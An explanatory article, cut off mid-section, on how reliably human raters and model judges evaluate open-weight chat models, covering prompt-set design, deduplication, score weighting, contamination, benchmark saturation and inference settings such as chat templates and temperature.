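# Automatic and Human Evaluation of Open-Source Chat Models: How Reliable Each Is

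## What is compared when a chat model is evaluated

A chat model is a language model that responds to requests in everyday language, such as to answer a question, shorten a letter, write a program or play a character. Developers compare chat models by giving each one the same prompt set, a fixed collection of requests. The answers are then judged by people or by a second language model, and these judgements determine each model's score and ranking.

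A chat model starts as a language model, which predicts the next piece of text from the text before it. At that stage, it may continue a question with three more questions. In instruction tuning, developers train it further on examples that pair a request with a good answer, until it responds to requests instead of extending them. Many then also train it on people's preferences between answers.

Training sets the model's parameters, or weights, which are billions or trillions of numbers. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Such models are often called "open-source", but *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard (Lambert, 2026), reserves that term for releases that also include the training data and code. By that definition, Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot AI's Kimi are open-weight, while OLMo, from the research institute Ai2, is open-source. Mozilla's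 *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which comes with the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Outside evaluators can run a model and repeat a test on it with only the weights, but without the training data they cannot easily find out whether the model was trained on the test prompts.

### Three ways to score an answer

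The question "What is 17 times 6?" has one right answer, but a request like "Help me tell my landlord that the heating is broken" has too many good answers to list, some short and firm, others long and friendly. For this reason, *Towards Better Instruction Following Language Models for Chinese* (Ji, Gong and colleagues, 2023) includes no reference answers for the rewriting, text generation and brainstorming prompts in its test. The paper comes from the team behind BELLE, an open Chinese chat model project at the company Beike.

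The most direct way to score such answers is to ask people. A reader sees a request and either grades one answer or chooses between two. Human judgement is a sensible standard because chat models exist to serve people, but collecting it is slow and expensive, and readers often disagree.

A computer program can instead apply a fixed rule, such as running generated code against tests, comparing a final number with the correct one, or checking whether a reply stays under 100 words. Rules cost almost nothing to apply and give the same result every time, but they cover only what someone has specified. For free text, researchers in translation and summarisation long relied on looser rules such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words and phrases an answer shares with a reference text written by a person.

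An example shows how overlap fails. Suppose a user asks a model to put "The meeting is off" into formal English, and the reference text is "The meeting has been cancelled."

| Answer | Reference words it contains | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| "The meeting has been confirmed." | 4 of 5 | No, it means the opposite |
| "We regret that our session will no longer take place." | 0 of 5 | Yes |

Longer texts and several references soften the problem without removing it, because the measure has no access to meaning.

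The third option is a judge, a language model that scores the answers of other models. The evaluator writes a prompt containing the request, the answer, the criteria and sometimes a reference text, and the judge returns a grade or a verdict, often with a reason. A capable judge can recognise that "the session will no longer take place" means the same as "the meeting is cancelled". The evaluator can switch it from grading letters to grading role play by changing the instructions. But a judge can favour an answer because it is long or because it comes first in the prompt, and the evaluator can't detect this from the score alone.

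Human raters and judge models can both work in two formats. In pairwise comparison, the rater sees two answers to the same prompt and says which is better, sometimes with the option of a tie. In single-answer grading, the rater scores one answer on its own. Choosing between two answers is usually easier than deciding whether one of them deserves a 7 or an 8, but comparing every pair of models takes more work. Ten models form 45 pairs but need only ten sets of single-answer grades. Many evaluators avoid most of those pairs by comparing every model with one fixed baseline.

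### Reliability, validity and agreement

A score from any evaluation method can be unreliable, invalid, or both. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it captures what it is meant to capture. A scorer that awards one point per word is perfectly reliable because it returns identical scores on every run, but it is nearly worthless as a measure of helpfulness, since any model can raise its score by padding. A single tired reader who says which of two answers helped her more is judging the right thing, but she may decide differently tomorrow. Averaging over many readers reduces that kind of error, but averaging cannot make word count a valid measure of helpfulness.

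Ji and colleagues set the models' temperature, which controls how random the output is, to almost zero to limit the role of chance in the answers. When they looked at individual cases, they found that improvements in the score did not match what a user would experience. They attributed this to the prompt set, which covered too few kinds of use.

An evaluator who wants to use a judge in place of people has to compare its verdicts with theirs, and can compare them at two levels. Item-level agreement means that the judge and a person reach the same verdict on a given prompt. System-level agreement means that the judge and the people rank the models in the same order.

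A judge can rank two models the same way people do and still disagree with them about many individual answers. Suppose people compare models A and B on 100 prompts and prefer A on 60. A judge also prefers A on 60, so the win rates and the ranking are identical, but the two sets of 60 may contain different prompts. If the judge picked its 60 at random, it would match the people on about 52 prompts (36 where both chose A and 16 where both chose B). In the worst case, they would match on only 20. The judge in this example gives the right result for someone who wants to know which model is better overall, perhaps by luck, but it is useless to a developer who wants to find the answers that went wrong.

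### How the practice began in 2023

Meta released the weights of its language model LLaMA in February 2023. Within weeks, small teams were turning it into chat models, and each team needed a way to show that its model was good. Ji and colleagues collected the teams' evaluation methods in an overview that April.

| Project | Training data | Test prompts | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 52,000 examples from OpenAI's text-davinci-003 | 252 | People |
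| LLaMA-GPT4 | 52,000 examples from GPT-4 | 252, and Vicuna's 80 | People on the 252, GPT-4 on the 80 |
| Vicuna | 70,000 conversations that users had with ChatGPT and shared | 80 | GPT-4 |
| Koala | Four public datasets | 180 from a research set, 180 real queries from the web | People |
| Dolly, Dolly 2.0, Baize | Between 15,000 and 52,000 examples | None | Nobody; the developers showed sample answers |

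Alpaca's developers, at Stanford, used a blind pairwise comparison in which raters chose between answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003, the model that had produced Alpaca's training data. Vicuna's developers had GPT-4 do the whole evaluation. Because both the prompts and the raters differed, nobody could tell from these results whether Vicuna was better than Koala. With 80 prompts, a single changed verdict also moves a win rate by more than a percentage point. Ji and colleagues criticized existing assessments for being either too small or reliant on people alone, and warned against declaring a model equal to ChatGPT based on a few test samples.

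A small team may still turn to a model judge because human grading takes so long. The BELLE team's main experiment compared eight versions of its own model with ChatGPT on 1,000 prompts, which makes 9,000 answers. At two minutes per answer, one person would need 300 hours, or seven and a half working weeks, to read them all once, and would have to start again after any change to the training data. A model judge can grade the same answers in an afternoon or less, for the price of the computing. The BELLE team used ChatGPT as its judge but did not trust its grades on mathematics and code, so it reported a separate score that excluded both.

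### What a wrong ranking costs

Choosing a model from a wrong ranking wastes money and time. The model card for one current open-weight model, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, the weights alone fill 2.8 terabytes of memory. A company that picks such a model because of a misleading score will rent the machines and adapt its software before it notices the mistake. In Mozilla's published survey of 1,411 developers, 18% named difficulty in evaluating or comparing models as a challenge. The most common challenge, named by 27%, was high computing costs, which a bad choice also increases.

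Misleading scores also harm people who train models, because they use scores to decide what to do next. When Ji and colleagues added 500,000 examples of their own to the training data, the score rose from 0.670 to 0.762 on a scale from 0 to 1. ChatGPT scored 0.824. This was by far the largest gain in their experiments, but they noted that part of it might have come from the new examples resembling the test prompts. A team that took the whole gain at face value would spend its next budget on more of the same data, and its users might notice little difference.

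### The leading open-weight models in late 2026

The field has grown well beyond LLaMA's descendants. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranks models as of December 3, 2026 on the Progress Index, a scale from the independent tester Artificial Analysis for comparing models over time. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points, and Amazon Ergo led those from the United States with 323. The best proprietary model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, had 368. Kimi was 93 days behind the proprietary frontier, and Ergo was 177 days behind. The French company Mistral released the weights of another recent model, the trillion-parameter Mistral Large 4, on October 29 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*).

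Developers' release pages lead with automatic benchmarks, mostly for agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools. Terminal-Bench 4.0, for example, sets tasks on a computer's command line and checks the outcome with fixed tests. Kimi's release page reports that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on it and 61.2% on an in-house coding benchmark. Independent indexes have a similar emphasis. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* lists Terminal-Bench, scientific programming and the question set Humanity's Last Exam among the ten tests behind the Intelligence Index.

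Amazon (2026) published the widest comparison. These are four of its twelve tests:

| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Amazon Ergo | Mistral Large 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI SWE (Amazon's own, software engineering) | 58.6 | 65.4 | 39.4 |
| DeepSWE (public, software engineering) | 77.9 | 74.2 | 59.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (public) | 63.3 | 46.2 | 30.1 |
| GDPval-AA 1.0 (public, professional work) | 89.0 | 86.2 | 86.7 |

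Ergo has the best score of any open-weight model on all three of Amazon's internal tests, and Kimi K3.1 Pro has the best on eight of the nine public ones. Amazon considers its internal tests the most objective because it keeps their data out of training. This is a fair argument against public tests, whose content can leak into anyone's training data, but a company may still build its tests around the same kinds of work it builds its model for.

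The figures also depend on who runs the test. Mistral reports 41% for Mistral Large 4 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, eleven points above Amazon's result for a model of the same name. Amazon's result is close to the 28% Mistral reports for the earlier preview version, so the two companies may not have tested the same weights. Different settings could also produce this gap.

Some comparisons still rely on human judgement. Mozilla notes that Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, entered a public ranking of website code in first place, based on blind votes by developers. Mistral cites blind pairwise comparisons on code by Surge, a company that supplies human raters. The graders preferred Mistral Large 4 to GLM-5.3 and to Kimi K3 on 64% of prompts each, and to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 56%, but they preferred it to the proprietary Claude Opus 5.5 on only 22%. The results shown do not include Kimi K3.1 Pro,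 which was announced six days before Mistral's release.

Mistral describes its model as effectively tied with GLM-5.3 on an automatic index of coding agents, but human judges preferred Mistral's model on nearly two prompts in three. The tasks were different, so the results do not contradict each other, but each would give a buyer a different idea of how far apart the two models are. Both results also provide little evidence of how well the models rewrite a letter or hold a conversation. Mozilla reports that Moonshot itself conceded that Kimi K3 still trailed the best closed models in conversational polish.

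## Building a prompt set that covers many scenarios

A prompt set is a sample of the requests that people make of chat models. Users send millions of requests, but a developer can test only a few hundred or a few thousand. How models rank therefore depends on which requests the developer picks, how hard they are and how much each one counts. Developers usually list the scenarios first, then find prompts for each, remove duplicates, set the difficulty, add reference answers or checklists, choose weights, and keep the finished set out of training data.

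### Listing the scenarios

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, with ten in each of eight categories: writing, role play, extraction, reasoning, mathematics, coding, knowledge of science and technology, and knowledge of the humanities and social sciences. Every question has a follow-up. In one, the user requests a travel blog post about Hawaii and then a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. A model that handles single requests well can fail here because it has to work with its own earlier answer. With only ten questions per category, one poor answer noticeably lowers the category's score, and many kinds of coding and writing are left out.

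Xie, Yao and colleagues (2023) drew up a far longer list for the Chinese company Tencent in *TencentLLMEval*. It divides seven major areas, such as reasoning, dialogue and safety, into more than 200 categories and then into more than 800 tasks. The full set has over 75,000 questions, roughly 90 per task. Tencent released just over 3,000 of them, about four per task, so outside developers can use them to compare models by area but hardly by task.

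A prompt set's scores don't measure performance in scenarios it omits. BELLE's 1,000 Chinese prompts, which Ji and colleagues used, cover nine scenarios: rewriting, text generation, brainstorming, classification, summarising, extraction, general-knowledge questions, questions about a supplied text, and mathematics and code. They don't test how well a model holds a longer conversation. When the team added real users' conversations with ChatGPT to a model's Chinese training data, the score fell from 0.679 to 0.670. The team suspected that the model might have become better at conversation in ways the test did not measure, so a developer relying on the score alone could have discarded useful data.

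### Finding the prompts

People can write the prompts by hand. Tencent used 50 question writers from different backgrounds, gave them a description, question templates, and sample questions and answers for each task, and had reviewers check their work in three rounds. Writing prompts this carefully is expensive. GPQA, a set of 500 expert-written multiple-choice questions, cost more than $120,000, according to Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*. Writers also have to guess what users want, and may imagine tidier requests than users really send.

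Language models can write prompts cheaply, and BELLE's prompts began this way. In *Exploring the Impact of Instruction Data Scaling on Large Language Models*, Ji, Deng and colleagues (2023) translated Alpaca's seed examples into Chinese, changed some that relied heavily on Western culture, and had ChatGPT write many more in the same style. They set aside 2,210 of the resulting prompts, in twelve categories, as a test set. This method tends to produce repetitive prompts. The BELLE team found that ChatGPT's output often repeated certain topics, and that the whole conversations it generated were often about weather queries and airline bookings.

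*The BiGGen Bench* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2025) combines items written by people with items written by GPT-4. Eighteen co-authors each wrote 25 items, and native speakers of ten languages added more. The team then dropped 23 tasks, mostly because they were confusing or too easy, leaving 77 tasks with five items each. GPT-4 doubled the number of items, using the human ones as examples. It produced five candidates for each new item, and the team kept the one with the lowest similarity score. Finally, co-authors checked items they had not written. They revised those that one of the two checkers faulted and deleted the five that both faulted, which left 765 items.

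The remaining source of prompts is what users have already typed. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi et al., 2024) describes AlpacaEval's 805 instructions as representative of what people asked Alpaca's web demo. *WildBench* (Lin, Deng et al., 2024) found many of them too simple. One is "What is the capital of Australia?", and more than 20 ask for recipes. Only 6% concern coding and 3% mathematics. WildBench's own requests are drawn from WildChat, a collection of a million conversations between users and chatbots. They average 979 characters, compared with 165 in AlpacaEval. One asks for the complete file structure for a realistic business simulation that runs in a text terminal.

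Real conversations need filtering, and every filter narrows the sample. Lin and colleagues removed requests shorter than ten tokens (words or pieces of words) or longer than 3,000, conversations of more than five turns, non-English text, and toxic exchanges. They had good reasons for each step, but the test no longer covers how a model behaves towards an abusive user or someone who types only three vague words.

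To cover other languages, developers can translate an existing prompt set or write a new one. For *MaXIFE*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2025) collected everyday questions through a questionnaire and had two language models write variations. They then translated the resulting 795 prompts from English into 22 other languages, and native speakers reviewed the translations. Because the prompts are the same in all 23 languages, a lower score in one language suggests that the model has a weaker command of it. The models they tested did much worse in languages with few digital resources.

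Translated prompts can overstate how well a model will perform for its users. *CIF-Bench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared models' scores on English tasks translated into Chinese with their scores on new tasks created in Chinese. Four of the five best models scored 1.5 to 3.8 points lower, out of 100, on the new tasks. Some of the gap may arise because the new tasks are harder, since they include different kinds of task, such as complex role-playing games.

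| Prompt set | Size | Where the prompts come from | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 80, each with a follow-up | Its developers | 8 categories, 10 questions each |
| BELLE | 1,000 | ChatGPT, from translated examples | 9 scenarios of unequal size |
| TencentLLMEval | Over 75,000, of which 3,000 or so are public | 50 question writers | 7 areas, over 200 categories |
| AlpacaEval | 805 | Existing datasets | More than half are requests for information |
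| WildBench | 1,024 | WildChat users | 12 categories, in roughly the proportions of real use |
| Arena-Hard | 500 | Visitors to a public voting site | 250 topics, more than half coding |
| BiGGen Bench | 765 | Its authors, native speakers and GPT-4 | 9 capabilities, 77 tasks |
| MaXIFE | 795 in each of 23 languages | Questionnaires and two language models | 47 kinds of instruction |

### Removing duplicates

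Twenty recipe requests make up about 2.5% of AlpacaEval's prompts, almost as large a share as all of its mathematics prompts. A model with a good style for recipes therefore gains an unintended advantage on the benchmark.

Duplicates rarely match word for word, so developers compare meanings. An embedding model turns each prompt into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to prompts with similar meanings. The cosine similarity of two lists measures how close they are and reaches 1 when they point in the same direction. Lin and colleagues discarded prompts whose similarity to another prompt exceeded 0.9, a threshold they set by inspecting examples. They also kept only the last conversation from each device, because one person can send many requests about the same hobby that are worded differently but need the same skill.

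A threshold like this catches "How do I cook lentil soup?" and "Give me a lentil soup recipe" as too similar. It may well miss the similarity between a prompt for a lentil soup recipe and one for an apple cake recipe. A developer who wants to limit recipes as a group has to sort the prompts by topic first, then cap the number from each topic.

Ji and colleagues also removed prompts with similar meanings from BELLE's earlier set, which went from 2,210 prompts to 1,000. The same revision dropped translation and step-by-step reasoning as separate categories, so duplicates may not explain the whole reduction. Even so, a prompt set written by a model is likely to lose a good share of its prompts when duplicates are removed.

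### Setting the difficulty

A prompt doesn't help rank models if they all answer it well or all fail it. In BELLE's comparison of nine systems, text generation scores ranged only from 0.818 to 0.984. Scores on general-knowledge questions ranged from 0.355 to 0.690, a spread about twice as wide, so those prompts separated the systems better. High scores can also come from a lenient scorer. In their earlier paper, Ji and colleagues suspected that ChatGPT graded brainstorming generously because the task has no clear standard of quality.

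WildBench used three models from early 2024 to rate each task's difficulty on a five-point scale. Lin and colleagues discarded the tasks that all three rated easy or very easy, then selected 1,500 of the rest, keeping the mix of categories close to that of the original conversations. Human reviewers then removed nonsensical requests, leaving 1,024 tasks.

Li and colleagues automated the whole selection with a procedure called BenchBuilder, which they used to make Arena-Hard. The raw material came from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a request to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The selection had five steps:

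1. The team took 200,000 prompts from the site and removed duplicates, longer conversations and everything that was not in English.
2. A program grouped the prompts by their embeddings into 4,000 topics.
3. GPT-4-Turbo checked every prompt for seven qualities and gave one point for each. The qualities were specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world application.
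4. The team discarded prompts with fewer than six points and topics with an average below five. Just over 500 topics survived.
5. From 250 of these topics, picked at random, the team drew two prompts each.

The scoring cost about $500 with GPT-4-Turbo and would have cost about $45 with Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model. To check the labels, the team had three other models label 200 prompts, and GPT-4-Turbo matched their majority label 85.6% of the time. This shows that models agree about what makes a prompt demanding, but not whether people would agree with them. In a second, more persuasive check, stronger models beat weaker ones by a wider margin on prompts with more points.

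To test whether the selection helps, Li and colleagues used BenchBuilder to pick 250 prompts from 150,000 WildChat requests, and drew another 250 from WildChat at random. They ranked models on each set using GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, then compared both rankings with Chatbot Arena's, which is based on human votes. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where 100% means an identical order, was 91.5% for the selected prompts and 45.5% for the random ones.

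The random set did worse even though its requests are closer to what the voters themselves might ask. This may be because most ordinary requests are easy, so capable models answer them about equally well and chance differences decide their order. That is probably only part of the explanation, because the random set still separated 75.6% of the model pairs with non-overlapping confidence intervals. For some of those pairs, it must have produced a clear ranking that the voters did not share. The judge may have rewarded features such as length when the answers differed little in substance. The random result comes from a single draw of 250 prompts, but two random sets of 500 prompts from Chatbot Arena also did clearly worse than Arena-Hard.

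Choosing prompts for difficulty changes what the set covers. When Arena, the organisation behind Chatbot Arena, scored its visitors' prompts for the same seven qualities in 2024, only about 20% met the cut-off of six. A request for help with a letter to a landlord would almost certainly fail because, although it is practical and fairly specific, it needs little domain knowledge or technical accuracy. Flirting by text message was among the low-scoring topics, while game development and mathematical proofs were among the high-scoring ones. Lin and colleagues count more than 57% of Arena-Hard as coding and debugging. Li and colleagues concede that their seven qualities may favour technical subjects.

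A technical prompt set could predict the general ranking of 2024 models because those that handled hard technical requests well also tended to win votes overall. This may not hold for a particular pair of models. For example, a developer could train a model intensively on code and raise its Arena-Hard score while making it worse at writing letters. A company that wants help with correspondence therefore needs prompts about correspondence. Many of these may be too easy to separate the candidates, but the company can compensate by using more of them. WildBench restores the original mix of categories, which is a reasonable compromise, although it still lacks the easy requests within each category.

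### Adding reference answers and checklists

Without a reference answer, raters must decide for themselves what a good answer looks like. References help when the range of good answers is narrow. For BELLE's first set, annotators corrected ChatGPT's answers to make the references. Correcting is faster than writing from scratch, but the references can keep ChatGPT's phrasing and choice of detail. This might favour models trained on ChatGPT's output, as BELLE's were. Tencent's question writers recorded the answers they expected, and Xie and colleagues told raters to use these to understand the question, not as the only correct response.

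For open-ended requests, a checklist often works better. One WildBench user asks for a poetic essay of more than 1,200 words on how the G20 summit affects the global economy, with plenty of factual data, a discussion of the role of young people and references to ancient Indian history. Lin and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus turn each request into five to ten questions, then reviewed the lists by hand. For this request, the questions include whether the essay exceeds 1,200 words and whether it mentions ancient India. Using two models reduces the risk that a checklist reflects one model's preferences.

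Kim and colleagues supply a reference answer for every item in the BiGGen Bench, along with a scoring guide that describes what an answer must achieve to earn each score from 1 to 5. For a story about a boy who wants to knock down a sandcastle, for example, an answer may need to predict that his friend will talk him out of it by reminding him of an earlier experience. Raters would rely much more on their own taste if they were asked only whether the answer is helpful.

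Some requirements can be checked without judgement. In MaXIFE, each everyday question comes with one to three instructions, such as a length of 50 to 80 words. A program can check 32 of the 47 kinds of instruction, and a model judges the others, which concern matters like tone. This makes the test easy to repeat in 23 languages, with adjustments for details such as Bengali numerals and the full-width punctuation of Chinese and Japanese. However, the test only measures whether a response follows the instructions, and a birthday message of the required length can still be badly written.

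Checklists share this weakness to some degree, because they list what the user spelled out but can omit requirements that any user would take for granted. The G20 essay could pass every item on its checklist and still contain invented statistics, unless someone had added a question about accuracy.

### Choosing the weights

Scenarios rarely contain equal numbers of prompts, and the method of averaging can decide which model wins. Suppose a set has 600 prompts for rewriting, 300 for extraction and 100 for coding:

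| Scenario | Prompts | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | 600 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Extraction | 300 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Coding | 100 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| **Average over all prompts** | | **0.73** | **0.72** |
| **Average over the three scenarios** | | **0.63** | **0.69** |

The average over all prompts weights each scenario's score by its number of prompts, which gives model A (480 + 210 + 40) / 1,000 = 0.73. The average over scenarios, or macro-average, adds the three scores and divides by three. With the same answers and grades, model A wins by the first method and model B by the second.

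The difference comes from coding, which counts for 10% in one average and 33% in the other. If rewriting keeps twice the weight of extraction, model A leads as long as coding has less than a seventh of the total weight. Model A is therefore the better choice if 5% of users' requests involve code, and model B is better if 25% do.

Ji and colleagues used the macro-average because BELLE's scenarios differ in size, and the sizes reflected how the prompts came about more than what users need. Macro-averaging stops a large scenario from dominating, but it also makes the result more sensitive to chance in the small ones. In the example above, each coding prompt counts six times as much towards the macro-average as each rewriting prompt, so a few lucky answers in coding can shift the result.

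A developer also has to decide which scenarios count toward the main score. BELLE's main score excludes mathematics and code because the team distrusted the grades from ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) in those areas, and because open models were so weak there that their failures would have obscured differences elsewhere. The exclusion reversed the order of two models trained on users' conversations with ChatGPT, one with additional examples in Chinese and the other with additional examples in English. The model with the English examples led by 0.650 to 0.643 when mathematics and code were included, but the one with the Chinese examples led by 0.670 to 0.668 when they were excluded.

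Gaps this small may be chance, and the reversal depends on grades the team considered unreliable. Leaving those grades out was sensible, but the main score therefore doesn't cover two of the most common uses of chat models. The evaluator can restore these scenarios by scoring them with fixed rules.

Weights can also be based on real use. Xie and colleagues wanted the number of questions in each category to reflect its importance and complexity, and they judged importance partly by how popular a task was in live systems. A plain average over such a prompt set already reflects use. A company can build a similar set from its own records. However, rare requests then barely affect the score, including those where a bad answer does the most damage. If 1% of users ask about the dose of a medicine, a model could fail every one of them and lose only one percentage point. Publishing the score for each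 scenario beside the average lets readers notice such failures and apply their own weights.

### Keeping the prompts out of training data

Contamination occurs when test prompts leak into training data. This can happen by accident, because developers gather training text from the web in bulk. A model that has seen a test question and its answer may reproduce the answer without being able to solve similar questions.

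Li and colleagues looked for contamination in CIF-Bench by releasing half of its 15,000 items and keeping the rest private. They tested 28 models on both halves, with one wording of each instruction, and 25 scored lower on the private half. BELLE scored 0.397 on the public half and 0.145 less on the private half. The three models that scored higher on the private half all came from the company Baichuan.

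The private half also contains five wordings of every instruction, four of them unpublished. Averaging over the five made all the tested models' scores more stable. It also affected the ranking. Baichuan2-13B-Chat came sixth on the public half, with 0.512 against 0.589 for the leader, Qwen-72B-Chat. On the private half with all five wordings, it came first, with 0.529 against 0.519.

Leaked items are a plausible cause of the lower scores, but the private items may also be harder. Native speakers wrote most of them from scratch, while many public items were translations from existing datasets. Writing all the items in the same way and splitting them at random into public and private sets would make the comparison cleaner.

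Training data that merely resembles the test can also inflate a score, and the BELLE team suspected that its 500,000 added examples had done so. With those examples, the score for classification rose from 0.655 to 0.820 and for general-knowledge questions from 0.422 to 0.564, but for extraction only from 0.456 to 0.461. The average improvement would mislead a user who mainly wants to extract names and dates from documents.

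To measure the effect of similar data, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, trained models on mixtures with different amounts of data from Chatbot Arena, the source of Arena-Hard's prompts. As the share of that data rose from zero to 70%, the win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Some of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on Chatbot Arena, and their experience there prompted the study, but the experiment was controlled. Some of the gain may be real progress on the kinds of request that Arena's visitors make, so a buyer whose users ask for other things is unlikely to see as large a gain.

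Removing copies of the test prompts from the training data does not solve this second problem. The best protection is to draw the test from a different source than the training data. ChatGPT wrote both BELLE's first test set and its training data. If both have to come from one source, the developer can at least keep some scenarios or some users entirely out of the training data.

Developers can guard against direct leaks by keeping prompts private or replacing them. Lin and colleagues arranged with WildChat's maintainers to keep the conversations behind WildBench out of the public collection, and they issued a second version of WildBench two months after the first. However, outsiders cannot check private prompts for mistakes or repeat the test. Prompts also stop being private when the evaluator sends them to a model on another company's servers. Evaluators can avoid this with open-weight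 models by running them on their own machines, but if they then use a commercial model as the judge, its provider receives both the prompts and the answers.

### When a prompt set wears out

A prompt set loses value as models improve, even if it never leaks. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close together, near the highest score reached so far, that it can no longer rank them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 text benchmarks and found that nearly half were saturated, with older ones affected more often.

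To calculate their saturation index, they divide the gap between the best and the fifth-best model by its standard error, the amount the gap would typically vary by chance, and call the result R. The index is exp(−R²), which is close to 1 when the gap is small relative to its standard error and falls towards 0 as the gap grows.

Suppose the best model answers 90% of 1,000 questions correctly and the fifth-best answers 86%. The standard error of the gap is √(0.90 × 0.10 / 1,000 + 0.86 × 0.14 / 1,000), or about 0.0145. R is the gap divided by its standard error, 0.04 / 0.0145 = 2.8, and the index is below 0.001, so the benchmark still separates the models easily. But Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of questions with its square root, about 32, to stop very large benchmarks from distorting the comparison. That raises the standard error to 0.082 and lowers R to 0.49. The index becomes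 0.79, which they class as high saturation.

The finding that nearly half are saturated therefore depends heavily on this convention. When the team repeated the calculation with the true number of questions, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same class out of five. The order from least to most saturated changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92, so the evidence supports the ranking better than the count of saturated benchmarks.

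The study also found that keeping test questions private did little to prevent saturation, while expert curation helped. Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to be sure about the effect of privacy. The benchmarks compared for expert curation differed in age, which is also associated with saturation and may explain some of the apparent benefit. Privacy would not be expected to prevent saturation anyway, because models can also saturate a benchmark by genuinely improving.

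Sets like Arena-Hard score each model against a fixed baseline, which for Arena-Hard is a GPT-4 version from March 2023. Once every serious candidate beats the baseline on nearly every prompt, the win rates bunch together near 100%. A stronger baseline restores some of the spread. If the prompts have become too easy, the developer has to select new ones, which a procedure like BenchBuilder makes affordable. Scores from the old and new versions are not comparable, so older models have to be tested on the new version too. This remains possible for open-weight models as long as someone keeps the weights.

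## Running open-weight models so that the test measures the released model

Two teams that download the same open-weight model can get different answers from it. The weights only determine how likely each possible next token is, given the text so far. Other software turns the user's request into that text, uses the probabilities to pick each token, and ends the answer. An evaluator who sets up this software differently from the model's developer may be measuring the setup as much as the model.

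| Setting | What it controls | Signs of a fault in the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Chat template | Markers that separate the user's turns from the model's | The answer continues the user's message, includes both sides of a conversation or never ends |
| System prompt | Standing instructions placed before the conversation | An unexpected tone, persona or refusal |
| Temperature and top-p | How randomly the software picks tokens | Too high: odd words and lost threads. Too low: repeated phrases |
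| Answer-length limit | The most tokens a model may produce | Answers that break off or come back empty |
| Reasoning mode | Whether the model writes out intermediate steps first | Off: hasty mistakes on hard problems. Badly handled: working notes in the answer |
| Numerical precision | How many bits store each weight | Often none in short answers, more errors in long ones |
| Host | Which company runs the model | Any of the above, sometimes only on some days |

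### The chat template and the system prompt

During instruction tuning, a model sees conversations in one fixed format, with markers that open the user's turn, close it, and open the assistant's turn. The chat template reproduces this format when the model is in use. Leaving out even one marker can ruin the output. *Ambient LLMs* (2026) reports that a Llama model trained with a special token at the start of every document produces degenerate text without it. The evaluation software in that study omits the token by default, so the researchers had to enable it.

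However, templates don't raise every score. In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026), applying the template lowered accuracy on a sample of 200 mathematics questions for all six models tested. *Gaperon* (2025), which presents a set of English and French models, also found that some tuned models did better without a template on certain tasks. It ran each task both ways and reported the higher score. Reporting the higher score is defensible as an estimate of what a model knows, but it favours models whose two scores differ widely, and users don't run each task both ways and keep the better result.

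*The Price of Format* (2025) tested open-ended requests by having models write 32 answers to each AlpacaEval prompt and a scoring model pick the best. Chat-style templates produced better but less varied answers than bare prompts. A plain-language instruction without special markers did better still. A chat evaluation should nevertheless use the official template, because most people will use the model in that format.

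The official template can change after a model's release. *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, a post from the vLLM project, which makes a widely used program for running models, advises Kimi K2 users to use templates updated after a particular revision because older copies cause problems when the model calls software tools. An evaluator therefore has to record the template's revision as well as the model's name.

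A system prompt is harder to check when another company runs the model, because that company can add one without telling anyone. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) looked for such additions by applying the official template to a short message locally and comparing the token count with the one the host reported. Of 75 endpoints (hosted copies of a model) on the marketplace OpenRouter, 44% deviated from the official template. Nine consistently reported extra tokens, from one up to 25 for a copy of Llama 3.2 3B.

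Small additions to the system message can change the text of a model's answers. Wang and colleagues varied only the system message of five small models. When the message was a single space, a statistical test that compares output texts wrongly flagged three of the five as different models. With a customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens, it wrongly flagged four. The test detects any shift in wording, so the answers may have been just as good. But an evaluator who compares a model with a hidden prompt to one without can't tell how much of the difference comes from the prompt.

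### Temperature, answer length and reasoning

Temperature changes the token probabilities before the software picks a token. At temperature *T*, the software raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, then scales the results to add up to one. If three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, while a temperature of 0.5 squares each one, giving 78%, 20% and 2% after scaling. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 100%. A second setting, top-p, removes the least likely tokens. At 0.95, the software keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach 95%.

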